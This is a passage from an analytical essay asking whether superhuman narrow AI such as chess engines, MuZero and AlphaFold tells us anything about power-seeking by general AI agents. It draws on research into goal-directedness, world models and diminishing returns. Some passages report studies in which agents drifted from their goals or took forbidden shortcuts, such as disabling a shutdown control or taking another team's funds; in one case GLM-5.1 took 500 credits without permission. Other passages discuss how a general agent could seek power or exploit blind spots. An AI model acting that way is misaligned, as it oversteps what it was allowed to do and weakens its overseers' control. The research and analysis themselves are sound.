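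But *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the step from the claim that power would help agents reach many goals to the claim that agents will pursue power. Grace's weak pseudo-agents show how that step could fail. A system might run a shop profitably without ever trying to raise more capital, even if more capital would increase its profits. A utility maximiser, by contrast, would seek power if doing so helped it reach its goal. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could share a universe of red cubes, but they come into conflict if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

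For a general agent, then, it matters both whether its goals concern the world and whether it looks for new ways to reach them. The chess engines looked for new ways to reach their goals, but only within chess, and their goals did not concern the world. Accepting that they had goals is therefore no reason to lower the 0.99 by much. There would be more reason to lower it if an engine had strategic awareness, Carlsmith's term for representing the effects of gaining power, and had still gone on playing chess.

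### Measuring goals in language models

Most general AI agents run on language models. A user states an objective in ordinary words, the model plans the steps, and software carries them out and reports back. The objective can concern files, budgets or computers, so these agents can have goals about the world. Researchers have recently tried to measure how firmly agents hold on to their goals.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability. They asked how much of its ability a model uses for the goal it has been given:

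goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 centimetres on average, and full use of the model's abilities would give 18. If the model builds a tower of 17 centimetres, it scores 2/3, because it gained two of the three centimetres it could have added to the random average. A weak model can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

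Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on simulated block-building tasks. Measurements of the blocks were unreliable, but models could repeat them as often as they liked. Most models did not use their full abilities, and all of them measured the blocks less often when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured only once. Encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat. Everitt and colleagues note that training may also have given models competing aims, such as finishing promptly. A chess engine would presumably score close to 1 for goal-directedness, because it applies its full search to every move.

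Other studies test whether a model keeps the same goal over time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent tested tended to drift from its assigned goal over long tasks and under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each had to maximise the profits of an imaginary fund while messages urged it to cut emissions instead. All the models except the older GPT-4o-mini kept pursuing profit for 30 steps, with minor fluctuations. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several drifted too. Some identified the right goal but still failed to sell the shares that conflicted with it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests.

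A model might also fail without pursuing any goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones.

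Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That inference is reasonable, but the measure is only the share of errors that are random, which can rise even when a model makes far fewer errors than its predecessor. A consistent error also need not come from a goal, since a model may have learned something false. The tests used models from 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken.

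Looking inside a model can help distinguish a missing goal from a mistaken belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, found its way through grids. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time a locked door blocked the route, but it also picked up the key in 17% of runs where there was no door and the key was useless. The researchers also decoded the model's internal activity to map where it represented itself and the goal. On average, about 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate, so many of its failures probably came from a poor map rather than a missing goal.

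Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, went further and changed a model's goal by altering its internal activity. They studied a model writing programs in several steps and found a pattern of activity that indicates the next step before the model begins it. When they copied this pattern into the model while it was writing a program in a different language, it usually carried out the same step, with different code. The model keeps rereading the instructions and comparing them with what it has written to work out what remains, and does not seem to maintain the goal throughout. The researchers say that this counts as having a goal on some philosophical accounts but not on those that require a single lasting state. They add that models of this size do not reliably keep to a goal when they meet an obstacle.

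How agents respond to obstacles matters most for power. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models office-like computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's funds or disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those cases. When the shortcut was forbidden, blocking the approved procedure raised shortcut use from 4 in 210 runs to 37. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. When the shortcut was allowed, models took it more often if it helped with the task, which suggests that they used it as a means to an end. The study found no direct evidence of coherent plans against users.

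Money was useful for some of these assigned goals, but it is never useful to a chess engine. In one run, the model GLM-5.1 had to stop a cloud service from slowing down for lack of funds. It tried the approved savings first, was still 500 credits short, and took the 500 credits from another team's budget, noting that the finance department would sort it out later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

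## Did they have a model of the world?

The second part of the objection is that the narrow systems had no world model beyond their task. Researchers use the term loosely, for everything from video generators to learned simulators. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model does not have to capture every aspect of its environment. So it matters what a particular model covers. The game-playing systems had models of their games, some of them excellent, but none modeled the world in which people build chess engines, run them and switch them off.

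### Rules supplied and rules learned

DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules as a perfect simulator, so it did not have to learn what happens when a bishop moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three uses of the simulator during the search: computing the position after each move, finding the legal moves there, and detecting when the game was over. The neural network was used only to estimate which moves and positions were promising.

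MuZero, which the same paper introduced, had to learn its model. One part of its network turns what it observes, such as a board or the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third part, like AlphaZero's network, estimates which moves are promising and how the game will end, but it takes a hidden state as input. To consider a line five moves deep, MuZero applies the second part five times without using the rules. The only outside help it gets is a list of the legal moves in the actual position at the start of each search.

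Training adjusted all three parts together until their predictions matched what later happened in play and what the search recommended. Nothing required the hidden state to resemble a board, so the model could leave out any detail of the game that didn't affect the predictions.

The learned model was good enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpass it at Go. In Go, the model still worked well when the search ran for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In the Atari games, longer searches helped only a little, probably because the model was less accurate there.

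*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model becomes less accurate for ways of playing that differ from those MuZero used while collecting its training data. The network partly makes up for this by steering the search towards familiar moves. It would be somewhat reassuring if general agents had the same weakness, because an agent that had learned only from ordinary office work might be bad at predicting what would happen if it tried to take control of the company. But most general agents run on language models, which have also trained on a lot of text about people who tried such things.

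### Looking ahead inside the network

A chess engine's search looks ahead because people designed it to. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated whether Leela's network had learned to look ahead on its own. They removed the search, so the network had to pick a move after a single pass through its 15 layers. It still played very well, but it might have done so just by recognising patterns on the current board.

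Jenner and colleagues used chess puzzles with one winning move and a known best continuation. They started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one example, White gives up a knight, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. They wanted to know whether Leela already represents the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

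Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers could change the numbers for one square at a time. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different best move. Then they copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the network then chose a worse move, the numbers for that square must have held information that its choice depended on.

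Interfering with the square where the player's *next* move would land (the rook's square in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Interfering with the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to only 37%.

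Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information back from the later move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, deleting that single connection, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, cut the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or less. They also trained a simple formula to predict, from the network's internal numbers, where the later move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same method on an untrained network.

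This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but only in difficult tactical positions that the researchers chose because they seemed to require it. The study also followed just one line of play in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though this varies a lot with the position.

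Even when the network finds the right move, it may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the winning move but its last layers dropped it. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers favoured safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues countered this preference, the network found the winning move again in 71.7% of the puzzles.

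AlphaZero's network also represents much of what human players look for. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues scored positions from human games for concepts such as king safety, or whether a player could capture the queen. They then tried to predict each score from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. The sum accounted for more than 75% of the variation in the overall evaluation by Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine. They could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network represents the opponent's possible moves as well as its own. They could predict some concepts, many of them about pawns, only poorly or not at all.

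The method shows that the information is present, but not that AlphaZero uses it. These networks are rich models of chess, and AlphaZero's goes beyond human concepts in places. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that do not occur in human games, and four leading grandmasters studied some of the new concepts.

### Does AlphaFold model physics?

Proteins are part of the physical world, so a good model of them might apply more widely than a model of chess. Proteins fold into shapes with low energy. AlphaFold could judge a shape unlike any in its training data if it had learned roughly how energy depends on shape, but not if it had only learned to recall similar proteins.

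*State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) presents evidence that AlphaFold had learned something like an energy function. AlphaFold normally depends on the sequences of related proteins. Roney and Ovchinnikov withheld these and instead supplied candidate structures, ranging from nearly right to badly wrong. They scored each candidate by AlphaFold's confidence and by how closely its output matched the candidate, and checked whether better candidates got higher scores.

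They did this for 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each. The average rank correlation between score and true quality was 0.925, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. A specialised machine-learning method reached 0.831, and the hand-designed energy function of the program Rosetta reached 0.760. But AlphaFold predicted structures poorly when it had neither related sequences nor a candidate. Roney and Ovchinnikov therefore suggest that AlphaFold uses the related sequences to find roughly the right shape, and uses a learned energy function to refine and judge that shape. By "energy" they mean a score that is best near the true structure, not physical energy.

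Later researchers tested this idea on fold-switching proteins, which can take two quite different shapes. A system that had learned the physics should be able to find both. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) found that AlphaFold is weak at this and that some of its successes came from structures it had memorised in training (*AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*). Schafer and Porter (2025) tested the same explanation with a version of the network trained on fewer structures, and again traced some successes to the training set (*AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*). According to the review *Fold-switching proteins*, AlphaFold 2 and 3 can miss the second shape even when the related sequences contain clear evidence of it.

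Another way to test whether a model uses physics or recall is to alter a protein's sequence in ways that should physically change its shape. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* found that the predicted structures can stay the same despite such changes.

These results can be reconciled, because a network could learn a score that ranks shapes well for proteins like those in its training data and still reproduce memorized structures for unusual ones. The fold-switching results are evidence that AlphaFold lacks a general model of the physics, but they do not show that it only memorized individual examples.

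Which side is right matters little for the argument about power. At best, AlphaFold models which shapes suit which sequences. It takes no actions, so it has no means of predicting the effects of its own behaviour. It also has no representation of the laboratory that will use its prediction or the drug that might result.

### Gaps in the models of the games

Stockfish has the exact rules of chess and still misjudges some fortresses, which are walled-in positions like the dead draw described earlier. In a fortress, the stronger side can only shuffle its pieces until both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, at which point a player can claim a draw. Stockfish may not score the position as a draw until that point is within range of its search. Leela does no better on such positions.

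The developers could probably fix this. But they accept a change only if it holds up in a long series of games between versions of Stockfish, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them has not seemed worth the extra code. So even with a perfect model of what each move does, an engine can misjudge a position, because it can search only so far ahead and must then rely on an evaluation that can be wrong.

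Go programs have a more serious problem, because an opponent can exploit it deliberately, as in the human wins against a top program mentioned earlier. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress, credits Tony Wang and colleagues (2022) with discovering such strategies. In the best-known one, the attacker lets the program form a ring of connected stones and then gradually surrounds it, while the program still treats the ring as safe.

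This is evidence that a superhuman general AI might have blind spots that weaker opponents could use. But the attackers could practise as often as they liked against a copy of the program, and the program did not adapt. People facing a hostile AI might not have that advantage. The developers of a general AI would have copies to practise on, so this kind of testing could help them if they did it in time.

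### What the models left out

AlphaZero's network receives only 119 grids of 64 numbers each, as McGrath and colleagues explain. For the current position and the seven before it, the grids give the location of every piece and whether the position has occurred before. The remaining grids give the side to move, the castling moves still allowed and two move counts. None of these 7,616 numbers encodes whether the opponent is a world champion or another program, or whether AlphaZero is running on a laptop or in a data centre.

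When AlphaZero's search considers the other side's replies, it represents the opponent only as a source of legal moves, which it predicts with the same network it uses to choose its own. Nothing in the network represents a person who could get tired, take a bribe or switch the machine off. The network also has no representation of AlphaZero itself or of the engineers who could change its objective. MuZero's input is more varied, but in an Atari game it consists only of the screen and MuZero's own recent actions.

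Carlsmith calls this gap a lack of strategic awareness. To foresee what it would gain from more power, a system has to represent computers, the people who control them and its own dependence on both. Getting better at chess would not give AlphaZero any of this, because it would still receive only the same 7,616 numbers.

We earlier put the probability that narrow systems would gain no power, even if a superhuman general agent would, at 0.99. That estimate should therefore stay about the same, because no chess engine has had strategic awareness and still only played chess.

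General agents built on language models represent some of what the engines lacked. When the agent running on GLM-5.1 took another team's credits, it noted that the finance department would sort it out later. This is a prediction, perhaps a bad one, about how people would deal with what it had done.

### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to have one. The narrow systems might have lacked a model of the wider world simply because nobody gave them one, but under those assumptions a general agent would have one anyway.

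Conant and Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, as *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) recounts. Richens and colleagues object that under this theorem even a regulator that always does the same thing could count as a model. Their own theorem requires the agent to contain information about the effects of its actions.

They describe an environment as a finite set of states and at least two actions. Each combination of state and action has fixed probabilities for which state comes next. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can reach any state from any other.

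The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to reach it. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The theorem assumes that for every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. If *δ* is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as a perfect agent. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings or training.

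Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that somebody who only observes which actions the agent chooses for different goals can estimate *P* with an error of at most:

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

An agent that can handle longer goals must have a more accurate model. If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points for an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps, and at most 0.75 points for one that can handle goals of 10,001 steps.

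The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot often has to push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. We give it a goal it can reach in two ways. It must push the door on ten separate occasions, and the door must open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The robot commits to one of these two outcomes with its first action.

If *r* is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of coming true, so a competent robot chooses that. If *r* is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so it switches. We can infer from the switching point that about seven pushes in ten succeed. The robot could not choose well for every value of *r* unless something inside it depended on how often the door opens. We can recover the whole model by repeating this for every state and action. A less competent robot may choose wrongly when the two chances are close, which makes the switching point less precise,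 but longer goals make it more precise.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent doesn't need a world model if its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action. It has to identify the action most likely to work, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely that action is to work. This helps explain why a system can be excellent at a one-step task without representing consequences.

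They tested the method on a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents learned to reach longer goals, the recovered model became more accurate. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a related result for agents that perform well only on average.

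*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the unrealistic requirement that the agent sees everything, and its proof also covers agents that act partly at random. The result might not hold if delay were penalized, because some of the goals used in the proof concern facts the agent cannot observe, and the best way to reach them is to wander at random until they come true.

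### From the theorem to strategic awareness

The theorem applies to agents that can pursue many different goals. It does not cover AlphaZero, which has a single goal and cannot take instructions to, say, get both knights into the corners. An agent that could reliably run a shop, manage its accounts and repair its server would have to contain a model of how shops, accounts and servers respond to its actions. If its work depended on administrators who could suspend its access, the model would have to cover them as well. That comes close to strategic awareness, which a broadly competent agent would probably need even though the narrow systems could excel without it.

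The theorem is less informative about the events that matter most for power. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of leading to a shutdown. When *n* is 101 and *δ* is 0.1, the error can be as large as 1.5 percentage points, so an agent could meet the standard while treating the shutdown as impossible. A permanent shutdown violates the theorem's assumptions, because the agent could not get from it to any other state. A single chess game also violates them, because captured pieces never return.

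Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem also does not show that an agent uses its model to plan. Leela's network can represent a winning line and still play something else. A general agent might likewise represent a way to gain power and never act on it.

Sceptics can also draw support from the theorem, which implies that training an agent to succeed at a wide range of long tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world those tasks take place in. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent isn't guaranteed to succeed at long tasks in a world too complex or unpredictable for anyone to learn such a model. The agent would have to learn as it went along, and could learn only as fast as the world responded to its actions.

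## Does more skill bring less and less?

The first reply to the objection is that chess engines and AlphaFold are still evidence, even though they had neither goals in the world nor a model of it, because they show diminishing returns. If intelligence in general works that way, an agent could be far more intelligent than people and do only slightly better.

Whether more skill brings less and less depends on which input and output we mean. Extra computing power might add less and less to a chess engine's playing strength, extra playing strength might add less and less to its results, and a better answer to a technical problem, such as a protein's shape, might change little outside the laboratory. People often treat these as the same claim about diminishing returns, but the evidence for them differs a good deal.

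### Computing power and playing strength

A 2018 blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy shows computer chess ratings rising in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years. The ratings rose only steadily even though computing power grew exponentially, doubling about every 18 months, and chess algorithms improved at a similar pace.

The post uses this to argue against an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design better machines, which could design better ones still. If the speed of improvement were proportional to a machine's intelligence, intelligence would grow exponentially. But suppose designing machines is like playing chess, and the speed is proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence. A machine with 100 units of intelligence would then make progress only twice as fast as a machine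 with 10. After a time *T*, intelligence would have grown roughly like *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line. The post calls this very plausible but accepts that nobody knows whether designing machines is like chess.

The straight line comes partly from the choice of scale, because the Elo rating is itself logarithmic. The formula for expected scores gives these results:

| Lead in rating points | Own score ÷ opponent's score | Expected score |
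|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

All three columns measure the same improvement, but as the lead grows steadily, the ratio in the middle column rises faster and faster while the percentage on the right levels off.

Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 60 rating points. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it doubles 20 times in 30 years, which multiplies it by about a million and adds 1,200 points. In a match between them, the new program would score a thousand times as much as the old one. Returns to computing power still diminish on this measure, because doubling the ratio of their scores takes four times the computing power. But the ratio grows exponentially over time as long as computing power does.

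Draws distort the picture further. In *Time odds matches*, Stockfish 14 played against copies of itself that had more time to think. A copy with four seconds scored 55.1% against a copy with two, while a copy with 16 seconds scored only 53.4% against a copy with eight. More of the slower games ended in draws (89%, compared with 83% of the faster ones), which makes the gain from extra time look smaller. In the games that weren't drawn, the copy with more time won about four for every one it lost at both speeds, though the pattern is noisy, since the ratio was nearer two to one when the copies had four and eight seconds. In the thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a contributor to an engine developers' forum had similarly found that the gain from each doubling shrinks as play improves, but far less if one leaves out the draws.

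### Playing strength and results

Draws also limit what skill can achieve. According to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*, top engines with plenty of time often draw nearly every game from the normal starting position, so organisers make them start from unbalanced openings that favour one side. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won the main engine championship in early 2026 with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. In the 2018–19 final, 81 of the 100 games were draws. The fall in draws is probably due more to the choice of openings than to the engines.

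Correspondence chess shows the limit more clearly. Players have days for each move and may consult engines freely. According to the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA), 26% of the games in the first world championship final (1950–53) were draws. The share was 93% in the 30th final (2017–19) and 87.5% in the 32nd (2020–22).

Even that last figure overstates how often anybody won by playing better. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) sets aside one player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games and one apparent slip in entering a move. Only one of the other 120 games ended in an ordinary win. The champion, Jon Edwards, had spent thousands of hours trying to win one game and failed. His *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) reports that strong events now regularly end without any wins. The correspondence federation has since tried its own unbalanced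 openings, which players welcomed in *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum thread begun by Uski (2025).

So once both sides play nearly perfectly, more skill gains almost nothing. But this protects only players who are already close to perfect, and correspondence players reach that level by using engines themselves. An unaided grandmaster would not draw nine games out of ten against Stockfish. Similarly, if people had AI about as capable as a hostile agent's, and a careful defender could avoid losing the contest, the agent's extra skill might gain it very little. Without such AI, people would be in the same position as the unaided grandmaster.

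Chess also starts both sides even and has rules that end a balanced game in a draw. Few struggles over money or territory have either feature.

### From protein structures to medicines

Judges in the competition that made AlphaFold famous score each predicted structure out of 100 and treat 90 as equal to laboratory accuracy. The winning team's average rarely passed 40 before 2018. DeepMind's first version of AlphaFold reached nearly 60 that year, and the second reached nearly 90 in 2020. One of the judges said AlphaFold would change medicine, research and bioengineering.

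Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, first looked at laboratories that determine structures by experiment, the work AlphaFold might have replaced. The number of new experimental structures hardly changed. Researchers were using AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point for interpreting their own measurements. According to *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, NBER's summary of the study, this was especially common for proteins unlike any with a known structure. By the end of the study period, more than half of the new structures in that group relied on an AlphaFold template.

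Hill and Stein then compared proteins that already had an experimental structure in July 2021, when DeepMind published its first large set of predictions, with proteins that had none. Researchers learned little new from AlphaFold about the first group and a great deal about the second. Basic research on the proteins without structures rose by 16–25% relative to the others, and by 35–40% towards the end of the period. For example, the biochemist Andrea Pauli wanted to know how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. AlphaFold's structure for a little-known sperm protein suggested that it joined two others to form the part that the egg protein recognises, and her team confirmed this by experiment.

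Early drug research showed no such shift. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a given protein, and found no significant increase for proteins with newly predicted structures. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished. But the result fits how people develop drugs. Before testing molecules against a protein, researchers need good reason to think that it matters in a disease, and its structure alone does not give them one. Binding tests, animal studies and human trials follow, and most drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. The process usually takes 10 to 15 years. Even for HIV, with regulators hurrying, six years passed between the first structure of a key viral protein in 1989 and the approval of the first drug that blocked it.

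Suppose that working out a protein's structure takes one year of a twelve-year project. A perfect, instant prediction would shorten the project to eleven years, and no improvement in prediction could shorten it further. The returns diminish because the other steps still take eleven years, not because of a limit on AlphaFold's skill.

*AI in Science* (2025), which Google DeepMind supported, is more positive. In it, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45–49% more experimental structures, and that papers linked to AlphaFold were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. The increase in structures seems to conflict with Hill and Stein's finding that the total stayed flat. Both can be true if the researchers who adopted AlphaFold were about to produce more anyway, or if their gains reduced other researchers' output. Ampudia Vicente and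 Richardson matched researchers by their earlier careers, which makes the first explanation less likely but can't rule it out. Their own institute, Innovation Growth Lab, calls the effect on applied innovation moderate and mixed in *AI and science are colliding*.

This is the best support the narrow cases give the reply about diminishing returns, but it carries over to general AI only in part. AlphaFold sped up one step and left the rest to people, whereas a general agent could also read the literature, choose the disease, plan the experiments and write the application to the regulator. It would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond. But some of the delay exists because society demands proof that a drug is safe, and an agent seeking power might not care about such proof.

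### How far ahead skill can see

Barak and Edelman give a more general reason to expect diminishing returns. The further ahead one predicts, the more the outcome depends on things nobody can know. In their example, a large computer model predicts the weather for the next few days far better than a simple rule does, but for a date months away it can do little better than the seasonal average, which anybody can look up.

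A simplified calculation shows why extra skill helps so little at long range. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so the useful range of a forecast is roughly:

range = (time for an error to double) × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

If errors double every two days, halving the initial error adds two days to the forecast range. Making it a thousand times smaller adds only about twenty days.

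Barak and Edelman think that companies and countries are like this, because their future depends on many people who are hard to predict. They imagine one firm with AI engineers and a human chief executive, and another run entirely by AI. An AI adviser could recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and people could judge its explanation. But to have a real advantage, an AI chief executive would have to follow a strategy that nobody could check, like a queen sacrifice whose only justification is an enormous tree of possible replies. They see little evidence that such strategies work outside games. They expect AI engineers to far outdo human ones, but an AI chief executive to have at most a small advantage over a human.

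They add that long tasks are hard to learn. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a learner finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about four times in 100,000. Unlike a chess program, a chief executive usually can't return to an earlier point and try something else. This makes training expensive, though developers can reduce the problem by rewarding progress along the way.

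Sotala (2016) replies in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that the weather shows prediction has limits, but not that people have reached them. The supporting evidence comes from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The best volunteers, known as superforecasters, predicted political events more accurately than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other volunteers were 100 days ahead, so skill more than tripled the range of prediction in a field that had looked hopelessly uncertain.

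Sotala also reports evidence for the other side. Tetlock's earlier research found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than newspaper readers'. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting is impossible. They asked how anyone could have forecast the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

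But an agent can gain power over a century without forecasting the whole century. It can make a short plan, see what happens and plan again. Kahneman and Klein themselves count poker and warfare as fields where skill still helps despite uncertain outcomes, because good moves reliably improve the odds. An agent with a 55% chance of winning each of 100 equal and independent contests has about an 82% chance of winning more than half of them. With 1,000 contests, the chance is above 99.9%. Small advantages add up like this only if no single defeat ends the series and the opponent does not learn to cancel them. People would certainly try both to inflict a decisive defeat and to cancel the agent's advantages.

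One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that humans cannot match, while their argument has to rule out every such strategy. The logic is fair, but the AI would also have to know beforehand which strategy that was, and unpredictability makes that kind of judgement difficult.

### Chief executives and doctors

Barak and Edelman reproduce part of a table of Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests as evidence that long-term decisions reward intelligence less. The average score is about 5, and the standard deviation is 2. Doctors average 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8. Members of parliament average 6.4 and mayors 6.2. Chief executives average between 5.8 and 6.7 depending on the size of the firm, and those of the largest firms earn three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if the ability to process information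 were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

The table does show that they don't, but it is weak evidence for the rest of the argument. Chief executives average 5.8 at firms with 10 to 24 employees, 6.2 at firms with 25 to 249, and 6.7 at firms with 250 or more. Running a larger firm presumably involves more people and longer plans, so within this occupation the scores rise with the kind of difficulty that is supposed to make intelligence matter less.

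A more basic problem is that the average score in an occupation reflects who gets in, not how much intelligence helps them once they are there. Medical schools select for academic ability. Firms choose chief executives partly for experience, contacts and confidence, and some people inherit the job or found the company. Measuring how much intelligence helps would require comparing the results of more and less intelligent executives in similar firms. Barak and Edelman reply in a footnote that firms paying such salaries would be unlikely to overlook smarter candidates if they did better. But the candidates with the highest scores may lack something else the job needs, and an AI would not have to give up one to have the other.

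The scores also cover a narrow range. The gap between the average doctor and the average chief executive of a large firm is about a third of a standard deviation. It would be rash to use these scores to predict the performance of a system that could read every document a firm had ever produced.

### Where is there room to improve?

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. In her list of counterarguments, Grace points out that AI can vastly outdo people only where headroom is large, and nobody knows how large it is for the tasks that matter. She guesses that those tasks have a lot of headroom.

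Some tasks have little headroom because people already do them almost perfectly. No machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses. Forks, in Grace's example, may already be 95% as good as a fork can be, so a brilliant designer could not make one twice as useful. Other tasks have little headroom because they are too complex. AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people with computers already do.

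Headroom is likely to be large where people use clumsy methods. Before calculators existed, people could have guessed that a machine would far outdo them at arithmetic, because they can hold only a few digits in their heads. Headroom is also large where most of the time a job takes is spent thinking and finishing twice as fast is worth twice as much.

In competition, the returns to skill need not diminish for either side, because getting slightly better than a rival can always be worth something. But if both sides improve, neither may end up better off, as has already happened in correspondence chess. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with verdicts much the same as before.

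### Does a richer world reward intelligence more?

Yudkowsky argued in the comments on *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* that chess is a poor guide to how much there is to gain from greater skill in the real world, because a weaker mind is at a greater disadvantage in domains that are more complicated and less understood. He put noughts and crosses at one end of the scale, since a superintelligence could not beat a short computer program at it. He put a war between modern Russia and the whole Earth of the eleventh century at the other end, since Russia would win easily with tanks. He placed chess between the two, but much closer to noughts and crosses.

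Another commenter thought it at least as likely that extra intelligence would stop helping sooner in a more complicated domain. The commenter also objected to the Russian example because it includes Russia's factories, fuel and weapons. Two hundred people with only modern knowledge might not conquer the eleventh-century world.

The second point is a good one, because Russia's advantage comes from centuries of accumulated tools, not from cleverer soldiers. Yudkowsky himself notes that both populations are the same species. Still, somebody had to invent the tools, so the example does show how much room there was to improve on eleventh-century methods.

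Each side of the main disagreement has identified a different feature of complicated domains. These domains contain more undiscovered good strategies, which favours the stronger mind, but they can also make it harder to tell good strategies from bad ones, which limits its advantage. Mathematics has very many undiscovered arguments, and anyone who finds one can check it without waiting for real-world results. Politics may have just as many undiscovered strategies, but feedback is slow and ambiguous. If this is right, AI should pull far ahead of people in mathematics sooner than in forecasting.

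### The proofs of 2026

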